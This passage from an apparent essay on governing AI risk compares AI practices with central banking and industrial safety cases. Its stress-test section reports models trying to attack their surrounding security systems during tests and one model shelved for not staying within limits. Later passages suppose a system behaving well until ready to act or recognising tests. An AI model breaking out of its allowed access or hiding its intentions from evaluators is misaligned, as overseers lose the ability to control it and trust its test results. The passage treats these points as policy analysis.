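
Not building has the smallest worst-case regret here. If checks cut the possible loss from 20 to 5, building slowly becomes the best choice, with a worst-case regret of 5. So people with opposite theories can agree on a policy without agreeing on the odds, but they still have to estimate how much the checks help. Such estimates usually come from experience with smaller failures.

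Fed staff use rival models in a similar way. The simulations Powell cited also help the committee judge how likely it is that misreading the economy would push inflation below zero or above 5 per cent. The staff know roughly how large such misreadings can be because past ones are on record.

Stating uncertainty openly is even easier. Manski criticizes "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He thinks researchers make them because journals reward strong findings and the public wants clear answers. One variety, which he calls duelling certitudes, is common in debates about AI. Two experts give confident and contradictory forecasts, and each forecast depends on an assumption the other expert rejects. A forecaster can give an honest range without any past failures to learn from, but checking such ranges requires a record of outcomes. The Bank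 of England has published ranges for inflation since 1996, so anyone can count how often inflation fell inside them. People can check forecasts of AI capabilities in the same way, but not a forecast of a disaster that can happen only once.

Buffers for AI include backup systems in hospitals and power grids, stronger security than today's models seem to require, and staff who can still do the work themselves. They help on the correctable view and perhaps more on the gradual one. A hospital that kept some procedures free of AI would preserve its doctors' skills and could also measure any decline. No buffer could absorb the loss if humanity lost control for good, though better-defended systems might make a takeover harder. Bank regulators set the size of their capital buffers after studying losses in earlier crises. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so a government would be guessing at how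 much protection to pay for.

Stress tests depend on past failures too. The Fed can invent a plausible recession because it has seen many. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. This is a good test for a repeat of the July attack, but OpenAI devised it only after that attack had happened. Astra's result also did not guarantee that the next model would stay within its limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks because it did not do so reliably.

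When the worst outcome is bad enough, caution may call for a large step instead of a small one. In July 2012, the European Central Bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank announced a bond-buying programme that September, and markets calmed even though the bank never bought a bond under it. Investors believed Draghi because the bank could create as many euros as it needed. A threat to halt dangerous AI development would need similar power behind it, and no authority has such power over every developer.

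Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. They apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction against irreversible harm. If they are right, governments need not wait for proof. But the duty they describe does not specify how far to go, and governments would still need to weigh the irreversible losses from delay that Sunstein emphasises.

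### Requiring a case for safety first

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers have to make a safety case before taking a risky step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to persuade the regulator in advance, so the regulator can object without waiting for an accident.

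Requiring developers to argue that a system is safe fits the one-shot view better than any other practice, because they must make the argument while people can still reject the system. It fits the gradual view worst, because a developer could show that each new system was safe without anyone having to consider how all of them together were affecting people's influence.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for a system's safety. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may prevent one, the system may be trustworthy even without those controls, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. Fairly simple tests can support the argument from inability, but that argument no longer works for a critical model like Astra, at least for hacking. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on controls and on evidence that the model respects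 limits. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely on claims that are harder to test.

Safety cases in older industries also draw heavily on records of past failures. An engineer who claims that a valve will fail once in 10,000 uses can check records of valves that failed. Without such records, people may mistake a history without accidents for evidence of safety. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the type about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

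An AI safety case would therefore need a reviewer who can reject it, gains nothing from approving it, and treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do. Wildavsky would object that this is trial without error. His objection is strong for a tool whose failures people would survive, but weak for a system that could defeat everyone, because there might be no chance to try again after a failure.

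### How the practices compare

| Practice | What it needs | If errors are correctable | If one error is final | If harm builds slowly | Nearest AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, then correction | Visible, survivable errors | Works | Only before the critical point | May hide the harm | Staged release |
| Waiting for data | Evidence that arrives without the risk | Works | Works if research on weaker systems is good enough | Only if someone measures influence | Pauses in training |
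| Scheduled review | New evidence and a rule that can change | Works if frequent | Only before the critical point | Useful, with steady indicators | International AI Safety Report, AI Act |
| Different policies in different places | Harm that stays local | Works for local harms | Fails | Poor comparison, but preserves skills | US state laws |
| Surrogate endpoints | A sign checked against outcomes | Improves with incidents | Nobody can check it | No agreed sign | Dangerous-capability tests |
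| Trigger commitments | A trusted sign and an enforced promise | Works if enforced | Works only if the sign comes first | Poor fit | Company safety policies |
| Rival models | A list of credible theories | Works | Works | Works | Expert surveys |
| Stating uncertainty | Honest forecasters | Works | Works, but hard to check | Works, but hard to check | Published forecasts |
| Buffers | A rough idea of the loss | Works | May prevent the loss but cannot absorb it | Useful, especially human skills | Security, backup systems |
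| Stress tests | Realistic scenarios | Works | Doubtful if the model recognises the test | Weak | Attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Forceful early action | An authority with enough power | Seldom needed | Best suited, but no such authority exists | Hard to time | None on a large scale |
| Safety case | A sound argument and an independent judge | Works, at a cost | Best suited, if the theory is good enough | Misses combined effects | OpenAI's proposal |

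Using rival models and stating uncertainty are the only practices that are usable whichever view of AI is right. Neither prevents harm by itself, but both help people choose among the other practices, most of which work best if the least frightening view is right.

### Proposals to set the pace of AI

A central bank combines many of these practices in one institution, and some people want an equivalent for AI. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closest to proposing one in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). Their model was the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. The new board would watch for dangers from AI and coordinate governments' responses, but it would not set the pace of AI development the way a central bank sets interest rates.

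In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The call for coordination addresses the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge, that its rivals would not stop.

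The Taylor rule works because the Fed has an inflation target, a monthly measure of inflation and a rough idea of how strongly interest rates affect it. A similar rule for the pace of AI development would need an acceptable level of danger, a measure of the current level, and an estimate of how much a slowdown reduces it. Experts don't agree on any of these. Even though economists agree on the units of inflation, the Taylor rule can mislead when statisticians later revise the data.

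Anthropic has published one possible measure, an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is relevant because AI that improves AI could shorten the time people have to correct mistakes. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure measures speed rather than how close the danger is.

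When economists cannot measure the level of something, they can partly get around the problem by tracking how it changes. Powell mentions "difference rules", which put less weight on the gap between unemployment and its unobservable natural rate, and more on how the economy is changing. An AI authority could likewise slow development when serious incidents became more common, or when a new model's abilities exceeded its developer's predictions, without knowing exactly where the danger began. Companies would all need to count incidents in the same way, which evaluators inside the companies could help with. On the one-shot view, such a rule might still respond too late, because a capable system could behave well until it was ready to act.

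An adaptive speed limit would use the same readings to decide how far companies may scale up, but every developer would have to obey it. The Fed can set rates without asking another central bank, but a limit that covered only American companies would not slow a Chinese one. Companies that agreed to slow down could also break competition law. A government would have to authorise the agreement between companies at home and negotiate with other governments to cover companies abroad.
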